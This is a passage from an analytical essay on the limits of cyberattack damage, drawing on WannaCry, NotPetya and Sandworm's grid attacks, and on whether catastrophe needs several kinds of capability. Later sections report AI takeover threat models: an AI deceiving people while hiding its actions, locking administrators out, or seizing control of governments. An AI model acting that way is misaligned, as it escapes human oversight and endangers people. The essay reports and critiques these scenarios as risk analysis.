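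These claims come mostly from Microsoft, which was selling Windows 10, and "mitigated" could mean many things. A simpler explanation for why Windows 10 users escaped WannaCry is that they had already patched. A 2020 Microsoft report suggests that Windows 10 users had installed 90 percent of patches within a week. If they were anywhere near as quick in 2017, most of them already had the March fix, so their escape is weak evidence of how Windows 10 would have coped with a zero-day. Better evidence of improvement is that attackers now typically have to combine several exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone.

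Patching and better design can improve or weaken over time. Patching can't stop a zero-day exploit, but an attacker using one would still have to get past the newer protections.

### Differences between systems

An exploit depends on the details of a particular program. Before the patch, EternalBlue worked on about 400 million computers, a fifth of the world's two billion. It did not work on Macs, phones or most of the servers that run the internet. This limit on software attacks is a lasting one, but it is weaker when more people use the same software.

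Industrial equipment varies even more than office computers. In December 2016 Sandworm, the Russian group that later released NotPetya, cut off a power substation near Kyiv with malware that could in theory have caused lasting physical damage. Maschmeyer reports that the group had worked on the operation for 31 months. The destructive part failed because the hackers had not noticed that the equipment read network addresses in reverse order, so their commands went to the wrong addresses. Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded that the technique would be very difficult to use on a large scale.

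Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, thinks studies of cyber conflict pay too little attention to "one-to-multitude" attacks, in which a single operation reaches thousands of victims because they all use the same software. According to a 2003 industry report he quotes, worms spread so quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers gained access to 18,000 organisations through one product and exploited more than a hundred of them.

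Differences between systems also protect the world better than they protect any one company, because an organisation tends to buy the same computers for everyone and manage them with a few administrator passwords. Once NotPetya was inside an American hospital network, it infected every Windows machine there.

An attacker could widen a worm's reach by adding exploits for other systems. In the Bashe scenarios, reaching a second operating system nearly doubles the loss. But for each addition, the attacker has to find another powerful exploit and make it work reliably with the rest. It takes less effort to attack a system that many others depend on, as the criminals who broke into Change Healthcare did.

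Maschmeyer expects differences between industrial systems to shrink as manufacturers standardise equipment and connect more of it to the internet. That would make it easier to cause physical damage in many places at once.

### Attackers' reasons to hold back

Worms have been a poor way to make money. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that WannaCry's accounts received $250,000. The count by October 2017 was nearly $100,000, and the estimate may be higher because the price of Bitcoin had risen. North Korea has since stolen up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange, 6,000 times as much, though it may not be able to spend all of it. WannaCry would have earned more with a working payment system, but ransomware gangs often negotiate at length with each victim, which would be hard to do with hundreds of thousands of them.

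The more victims a worm reaches, the more governments want to catch its creators, which is why Conficker's operators barely used their botnet. Criminals also depend on the country they live in to leave them alone. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested the DarkSide group after an attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic dispute. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, has said it avoids certain sectors to prevent this kind of trouble. A worm is hard to restrict to chosen targets, and it may infect computers in the country that shelters its creators.

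States that release a worm also risk harming themselves or their partners. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, and WannaCry spread widely in China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade. North Korea has few internet-connected computers, so it has less to fear from its own worm than other states do. A state that uses a powerful exploit in a worm also gives up the chance to use that exploit for spying, which governments tolerate far more than sabotage.

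All of this depends on who the attacker is. Only four of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti list were clearly meant to make money. They think another four, including ILOVEYOU and Sasser, may have been meant to cause broad destruction. An attacker who wants chaos has no use for ransom payments and may not care about sanctions. No terrorist group is known to have released a major worm, but that could reflect a lack of skill as much as of interest.

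War may also change a state's calculations. Healey argues that cyber operations have looked limited partly because states were unwilling to take bigger risks, and that Russia might take them after invading Ukraine in 2022. Russia had good reason to disable Ukraine's computers that year, but a late-2022 study cited by Halstead and Righetti found that Russia had released no worm since NotPetya. This suggests that a state can remain restrained during a major war, though Russia may also have lacked a suitable exploit or preferred to keep one for espionage. Russia was also not fighting NATO directly, so the invasion does not show what it would do in such a war.

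Restraint is the attacker's choice, and it offers no protection against somebody who chooses differently.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer gives a more general reason why cyber operations disappoint the states that launch them. Hackers act through other people's computers, and they usually have to stay hidden until they are ready. He compares this to the work of a spy inside a foreign institution and calls both subversion. Hackers need time to learn how a system works, they are more likely to be noticed as they break into more machines, and a system they only partly understand may not respond as they expect.

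He concludes that attackers face a *subversive trilemma*, a trade-off between three things they want:

- *Speed* is how quickly an operation goes from the start of development to its effects.
- *Intensity* combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- *Control* is how well the attacker commands the target systems and the effects produced through them.

A gain in speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two, and attackers can maximise at most two of the three. Maschmeyer tests this on five operations against Ukraine that investigators have linked to Russia.

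| Operation | Development time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff fixed the disruption within 20 hours, and the vote went ahead |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power returned within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power returned within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting data loss in Ukraine, and heavy damage abroad |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Brief disruption at about 200 targets |

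NotPetya and BadRabbit seem to show a trade-off between how fast and widely an attack spreads and how well the attacker can control it. Sandworm built NotPetya quickly and it reached an enormous number of machines, but it also hit Russian companies and led to American sanctions and indictments. Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union, which Russia had been trying to prevent. Sandworm took twice as long over BadRabbit and limited how it spread, and the attack achieved almost nothing.

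The cases fit Maschmeyer's argument less well than they first appear to. He judges control by four signs: whether victims discovered the operation early, whether it failed to produce its effect, how quickly victims undid that effect and whether it caused collateral damage. NotPetya did badly on discovery and collateral damage, but it destroyed data as intended and victims could not restore it. Some of his evidence that Sandworm lost control also rests on the misdated software update. BadRabbit is an odd example of good control, since 65 percent of its victims were in Russia. Maschmeyer suggests that its public spread was partly a decoy for attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, which would explain why Sandworm accepted Russian victims but not why there were so many. Five operations, four of them by the same group, are also too few to establish a general law.

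Healey accepts that the trade-offs are real but doubts they are unique to subversion, since commanders planning bombing raids in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control. He would add secrecy as a fourth factor, because some attackers give up hiding to move faster. He also thinks Maschmeyer underrates attacks that reach many victims at once, and notes that the most successful operations in Maschmeyer's work, NotPetya and the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, both did this. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent.

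That reply may be right about states with urgent goals, but the trilemma limits how useful an attack is to the state behind it, not how much damage it can do. Sandworm gave up control of NotPetya, which made the attack less useful to Russia and more costly to everyone else, including companies such as Maersk. An attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible has little reason to mind losing control.

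Maschmeyer accepts that an attacker can also get around the trade-off by working very slowly, which allows both intensity and control but increases the risk of discovery over time. The SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for a long time despite having access to thousands of organisations. Healey notes that they could have restarted every infected system at a chosen moment. Restarting computers does little harm by itself, but the hackers could have used the same access to deliver a wiper.

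Poor control limits damage when it leads to mistakes like those in WannaCry. Such mistakes will remain a problem in software that nobody can fully test before release, though more time and better programmers would reduce them.

### Recovery

Most malware leaves the hardware intact, so the owner can wipe the disk, reinstall the software and copy the data back. Buildings and machines destroyed by a flood or a bomb take years to replace. Johansmeyer argued in a 2023 article, using cases from the energy sector, that reversibility distinguishes cyber attacks from physical warfare. When cyber attacks caused power cuts in Ukraine, for example, engineers switched to manual control and restored power in hours.

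Organisations can also keep working with pen and paper, as English hospitals and Maersk did, and some delayed sales are made later. This helps explain why Merck's losses from NotPetya were small relative to its total sales.

Before NotPetya, Healey observed that the effects of cyber incidents had been either "widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused". The later CrowdStrike outage fits the first description, and the five-week stoppage at Jaguar Land Rover fits the second. NotPetya is a partial exception because its damage was both widespread and fairly persistent, though far from permanent. It reached 65 countries, and Maersk took nearly two months to repair the damage.

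Some losses cannot be reversed. A factory can rarely make up every hour of lost production, and a late cancer diagnosis may do lasting harm. Recovery also depends on backups, which an attacker can try to destroy. Malware with an ordinary user's rights can encrypt that user's files, but it typically needs an administrator's rights to reach the backups. EternalBlue gave attackers even more control than an administrator has. NotPetya used such access to corrupt the records that a computer needs to start and to find its files, so victims had to rebuild whole machines.

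A worm that waited several months before acting could do more damage. Companies would have copied it into their recent backups, and some would reinfect themselves when they restored their systems. Victims would have to either clean those backups or return to much older ones. But the delay would also give security companies more time to find the worm.

Backups on disconnected disks or tapes are much harder to destroy, since software cannot erase a disk that is not plugged in. Malware could also ruin hardware by overwriting the startup program, as the Chernobyl virus did. But that program differs between manufacturers, so an attacker would need many versions of the malware to do this widely.

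The number of victims may matter more than how badly each one is damaged. Maersk had up to 600 people working on its recovery at once. If a thousand companies of that size lost their networks in the same week, they would need up to 600,000 people, many with scarce skills. Each machine would still be repairable, but waiting for help could turn a two-week stoppage into one of several months. The ability to recover therefore depends only partly on the nature of software attacks, and also on preparation and how many other victims need help.

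### What a determined attacker could remove

Restraint is the least dependable limit. Fear of prosecution and of harming allies held back Conficker's operators and probably Russia, but an attacker who wants maximum harm has set these concerns aside. Such an attacker would still need the skill to build a worm, and the states best able to build one also risk the most by releasing it.

An attacker can also do without control of the worm, as long as it works. Testing can remove mistakes like WannaCry's kill switch, but probably not every mistake in a program that must run on millions of unfamiliar machines.

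Patches are harder to get around because the attacker needs zero-days, which few besides the most capable states could find without AI or another leak.

Even then, differences between systems would limit a worm's reach. Each additional exploit extends that reach but takes time and money and adds something that can fail. Attacking a widely used supplier is the best way to reduce this limit, but it reaches only that supplier's customers.

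Of the limits on damage, victims' ability to recover is the hardest for an attacker to remove. An attacker can destroy connected backups and overwhelm the people doing repairs, which would make a stoppage longer and far more expensive. But an attacker using only software cannot reach disconnected backups, and would struggle to ruin the hardware of hundreds of millions of different machines. This protection depends on how many organisations keep disconnected backups and have practised restoring them.

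## Whether catastrophe requires several kinds of capability

Some researchers claim that no single kind of skill, including hacking, is enough to cause a catastrophe. In its strongest form, this claim means that a catastrophe requires a chain of steps in different fields. An attacker may have to break into computers, make a weapon, transport it and deceive the people who could intervene. Someone brilliant at hacking but unable to do the rest would fail, so progress in hacking alone would add little danger.

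Suppose an attack needs four capabilities, and one attacker in ten has each of them. The share of attackers with all four is one in 10,000 if the capabilities are independent, and one in ten if the same attackers always have them all. Capabilities tend to come together. A state that can recruit good hackers can usually recruit engineers and spies too, and an AI model that gets better at programming may also get better at chemistry. Needing several capabilities therefore protects much better against a lone specialist than against a state or a very capable general AI.

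### Who holds the claim

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, applies the claim to human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes his team's study of whether an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. The team concluded that the AI would fail unless it aimed at extinction, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept operating after society collapsed. According to The Sociable, the full RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, dates from May 2025.

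*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) extends the argument to any fast catastrophe caused by AI. On this account, the system would need enough intelligence and knowledge, a quick way to turn them into control of critical systems, and a harmful use for that control. This is a reason to think that several conditions must hold at once, but not that they require different kinds of expertise. The conditions are stages of an attack, and expertise in one field could be enough for all of them. WannaCry's creators used their extensive knowledge of Windows to take control of hundreds of thousands of machines and encrypt the files on them.

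Halstead and Righetti accept the claim for cyber espionage and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but not for worms. They cite a 2026 GovAI working paper by Matthew van der Merwe and Righetti, which is not fully independent support because Righetti worked on both. Their other source, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explains that a hacker has to gather information about a target, find a way in, move through the network and achieve the goal, usually without knowing how the system works inside. One wrong character can make the whole attempt fail. But these steps all belong to hacking, so they only show that an intrusion takes several skills within one field.

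Martin (2025), a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly writes in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* that the most sophisticated operations take years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure, organisation and some luck. His examples are Stuxnet and Russia's 2015 sabotage of the French television station TV5 Monde, both precise attacks on a chosen target. But precise attacks are not necessarily the most costly. Halstead and Righetti describe Stuxnet's economic damage as relatively limited, whereas NotPetya took about six months to develop and caused billions of dollars in damage, largely because it was not precise.

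### Writers who think software is enough

Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $10 billion to $150 billion for a future worm assumes that the attacker uses only software. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) also argue that cyber-weapons could be enough to cause a catastrophe. They think autonomous AI agents built for military hacking create a credible path to one.

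*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how hacking could do physical damage without anyone visiting the site. An attacker who controlled enough internet-connected thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes. The power surges might burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. At a water plant, false sensor readings could hide a dangerous mixture from the operators. If such attacks worked on a large scale, they would weaken the argument that victims can recover by reinstalling their systems.

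The best evidence against this comes from GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* It estimates that $100 billion of damage, at about $1,000 per person, would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is some 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. A ten-thousandth of that disruption would be a six-hour blackout for 280,000 people.

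The study looked at two routes: destroying important equipment, and setting off a cascading blackout and then prolonging it. In both, the main obstacle was coordinating different capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical bottleneck. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and infrastructure security, helps explain why. Some methods for attacking office computers also work on industrial systems, but the attacker still has to understand the equipment's communication protocols, the physical process it controls and the engineering of the particular site. Sandworm's 2016 attack near Kyiv did no lasting damage because the hackers missed one such detail.

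Grid attackers may have some room for error. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Lloyd's scenario in which taking down only 10 percent of the targeted generators causes a widespread blackout. The thermostat attack might avoid much of the site-specific work, since a single flaw could affect every thermostat of the same model. But the attacker would still have to control enough thermostats and predict how the grid would respond. No known attack has damaged a grid this way. GovAI considers a $10 billion grid attack qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one.

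For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), experts examined 13 high-impact past attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya, and estimated what each would cost to repeat. The most common bottlenecks were reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and weaponisation (preparing the malicious code). Where reconnaissance was a bottleneck, it cost about $45,000 on average. These results are weak evidence that hacking skill matters most, because the experts priced the work of a hypothetical cyber specialist at Google. That method could easily miss Stuxnet's spies and mock centrifuges, which made up most of that operation's cost.

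### Which thresholds software has reached

The disagreement is partly about what "catastrophe" means. Martin estimates the harm from WannaCry and NotPetya at more than $10 billion but calls it "not truly catastrophic". Yet both attacks probably exceeded the $1 billion threshold in California's AI safety law, SB 53.

SB 53 also covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, in the version its legislature passed in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework covers much larger harms, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

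| Threshold | WannaCry and NotPetya | Other events caused by software alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of damage | NotPetya yes, WannaCry probably | Several, including the attacks on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover |
| 50 to 100 deaths or serious injuries | No evidence of this | None confirmed in a single event |
| More than $100 billion of damage | No | None, even on the highest published estimates |
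| Thousands of deaths | No | None |
| Human extinction | No | None |

The $1 billion row depends on what counts as damage. Halstead and Righetti describe the California figure as economic harm, but the law refers to damage to property or loss of property. If a court left out lost sales, NotPetya's wiped data and repairs would have to reach the threshold on their own, and companies reported those losses less completely. The law also applies only to incidents involving an advanced AI model, so it would not have covered the 2017 attacks. The attacks still show that software can do $1 billion of damage by any ordinary economic measure.

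The total also depends on whether one adds attacks together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost the world far more than a "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year. Even if that is right, the figure combines a very large number of separate crimes. A society can absorb many small losses in different places more easily than the same total loss in one week, because most organisations are working normally at any given time and can help or replace the others.

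No recorded event shows whether software alone could cause more than $100 billion of damage. Worst-case estimates for a worm are close to that figure, which makes such damage plausible, but they rely heavily on judgement. The grid study covers only the grid, so it does not rule out damage on that scale by other means. The claim that catastrophe requires several capabilities has to hold for every kind of attack, so one workable attack using software alone would refute it. A worm that erased data on tens of millions of computers might be such an attack, since it would not require knowledge of how power stations work.

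Some estimates of the cost of a software catastrophe are much higher than the evidence supports. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out and people respond by taking systems offline. It bases its cost estimate on what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost had they hit the whole United States. Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87 percent of the island's annual output. The same share of American output would be well over $20 trillion. A software failure could close ports and cut off electricity, as a hurricane can, but a hurricane also destroys homes and power lines. A software failure that left these intact should cost far less.

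### Mass death and extinction

Martin argues convincingly that cyberattacks have rarely killed people because most societies do not leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled large numbers of flights, but the planes already in the air landed safely with backup communications and manual flying. Trains are supposed to stop if their signals fail. An attacker can therefore cause chaos in transport without causing crashes. Martin calls health care the glaring exception, because hospitals cannot safely postpone emergency operations.

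People could choose to give up this protection. If airlines or hospitals removed their manual alternatives to save money, the same attack would become more dangerous even if the attacker were no more skilled. Martin thinks the signs so far are encouraging, and notes that public roads still have human drivers a decade after many people predicted otherwise.

Biology may be a better test than software of whether one field can cause mass death. A contagious pathogen copies itself, much as a worm does, so an attacker would not need to deliver it to each victim. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research, done without AI, in which scientists modified potentially lethal bird flu viruses so that they spread through airborne droplets. It also notes that some state weapons programmes have failed at producing, stabilising and dispersing biological agents. A pathogen that spread well between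 people would avoid part of that difficulty, since the first people infected would infect others. Making it would still take materials and skilled laboratory work, but most of that falls within biology. The claim that catastrophe requires several kinds of capability is therefore doubtful for mass death in general, even though no software attack has come close to causing it.

The claim that catastrophe requires several kinds of capability is strongest for extinction. Vermeer's team found that firing every nuclear warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all, would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would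 have to find and kill them too. A few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable, but the attacker would need factories and a way to keep international monitors from noticing.

The Existential Risk Observatory disputes this in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI that had taken control of humanity could kill everyone with simple technology, for instance by ordering some people to kill others, and would not need to hurry. That may be right, but the AI would first have to take control of the world's governments and armies, which would probably require a wide range of abilities.

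Evidence about smaller disasters does not settle the matter either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that showing AI could cause severe disruption is much easier than showing it could cause extinction, and that each step between the two needs its own evidence. The 2017 attacks are evidence about the first few steps at most. An attack that costs $10 billion does not show that a better version could kill everyone, and a $100 billion attack may still be possible even if killing everyone is very difficult.

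### Whether the 2017 attacks were single-domain

One could object that WannaCry and NotPetya look simple only because somebody else had done the hard part. On this view, the cases support the cross-domain claim because the attackers combined a worm with a state's exploit research and, for NotPetya, a supply-chain operation.

This objection is right about how much skill the attacks took, but all of it was skill in hacking. Finding a flaw in Windows, altering a tax program's updates and stealing passwords from a computer's memory are different specialities within that field. Nothing in the public record suggests that Sandworm needed a spy inside M.E.Doc's maker or had to send anyone into its offices. By contrast, the Georgia Tech account of the January 2026 blackout in Caracas describes a cross-domain attack, in which a cyber operation cut the power while American special forces seized Venezuela's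 president, Nicolás Maduro. The soldiers were needed for the capture, though hackers could have caused the blackout without them.

In Halstead and Righetti's categories of attackers, skills from outside information security usually come in at the fourth level. A criminal group at the third level has the resources of about ten experienced information-security professionals, who can spend several months and up to $1 million on an operation. At the fourth level, which includes North Korea, an operation can draw on a hundred people, some of them specialists in human intelligence or physical operations. North Korea had these other skills available but did not use them for WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti's middle estimate for everything except the exploit is 12 person-months of work, which a third-level group could manage.

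The fact that states released both worms is harder to dismiss. State hackers had little reason to fear arrest at home, whereas fear of prosecution held back Conficker's operators. Protection from the police is an advantage that programming skill does not provide. However, it only makes attackers more willing to release a worm and does not help the worm spread. An individual who did not care about prison would not need it.

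The boundary between fields is also partly arbitrary. ILOVEYOU needed people to open an attachment, so it was a cross-domain attack if deception counts as a separate field. But its creator worked alone, and the only deception required was a tempting email. A more useful test is whether an attack would still have worked without everything outside its main field. ILOVEYOU would have failed without deception, and Stuxnet would probably have failed without its spies and test centrifuges. WannaCry didn't need deception, and NotPetya would have destroyed the same data without its false ransom demand.

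### How shared software supplied the reach

The attackers did not need expertise in shipping or medicine because ports and hospitals already depended on ordinary Windows computers. This counts against the claim that wide harm requires wide capabilities. As such dependence grows, the danger can increase even if attackers become no more capable. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that AI need not surpass people in every field to be dangerous. If many important institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure, one fault can affect them all at once, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage, which involved no attacker.

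Attackers can exploit dependence on shared software more easily to stop things than to make them do something specific. A worm can halt a port by wiping its computers, because almost any serious damage to them will stop the port. An attacker would have to understand a crane to make it drop a container on a particular ship. Wiping a water company's office computers is likewise much easier than poisoning the water without setting off an alarm. Software alone can therefore do enormous economic damage, but it is a poor way to kill large numbers of people unless stopping something is enough to kill them.

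### What defenders need

Patches, firewalls, barriers inside networks and offline backups would together have prevented most of the harm in 2017. None of these precautions required AI or knowledge of other fields.

These precautions may have to improve quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that spend little on security because they assume nobody will bother to attack them. If AI makes attacks cheaper, that assumption fails. AI should also let attackers write exploits sooner, so matching today's best defenders would not be enough. These organisations would need to fix flaws faster than anyone does now and use software that is harder to break.

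Even well-run organisations can be slow to patch. The *International AI Safety Report* cites Heartbleed, a flaw that left systems exposed for weeks after a patch was available. Administrators often have to test a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something important. AI-based defences might help, but hospitals may not be able to afford them and electricity companies have good reasons to be cautious about new technology, while attackers don't face these constraints.

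If a catastrophic attack requires capabilities in several fields, a defender can prevent it by blocking the step in any one of them. When an attack needs four steps and each has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 6 percent chance, and halving the chance of one step cuts this to about 3 percent. A grid operator could have prevented the Caracas blackout without knowing anything about the planned raid. This counts against the argument that only a general AI could protect society because defenders have to watch every field an attacker might choose.

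The argument for broad defence is stronger if there are many routes to catastrophe. If attackers had ten independent routes, each with a 6 percent chance of success, there would be about a 46 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Defenders would then have to cover all ten, but specialised teams could do this, with one working on software flaws, another on screening orders for dangerous DNA, and so on. A single system that understood every field would have an advantage mainly when the warning signs were spread between fields and no team could recognise the attack from its own evidence.

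Defenders already use general-purpose AI, but for fairly narrow work. In July 2026 the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to tell organisations which threats and fixes to deal with first, according to S&P Global. Gold Eagle needs Mythos for its knowledge of software, so a specialised model that was equally good at finding and ranking flaws would serve the same purpose. Defenders use general models because those are currently the best at this work, so their choice does not show that the work requires a general model.

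BlueDot Impact's *How AI Could Enable Critical Infrastructure Collapse* warns that operators may soon have only seconds to respond and may therefore have to let AI make critical decisions. Attackers could corrupt the data such a system learns from, and people would be leaving irreversible choices to a system they do not fully understand. NotPetya spread through Maersk fast enough to make the worry about speed reasonable, but a barrier that is already in place does not need to react.
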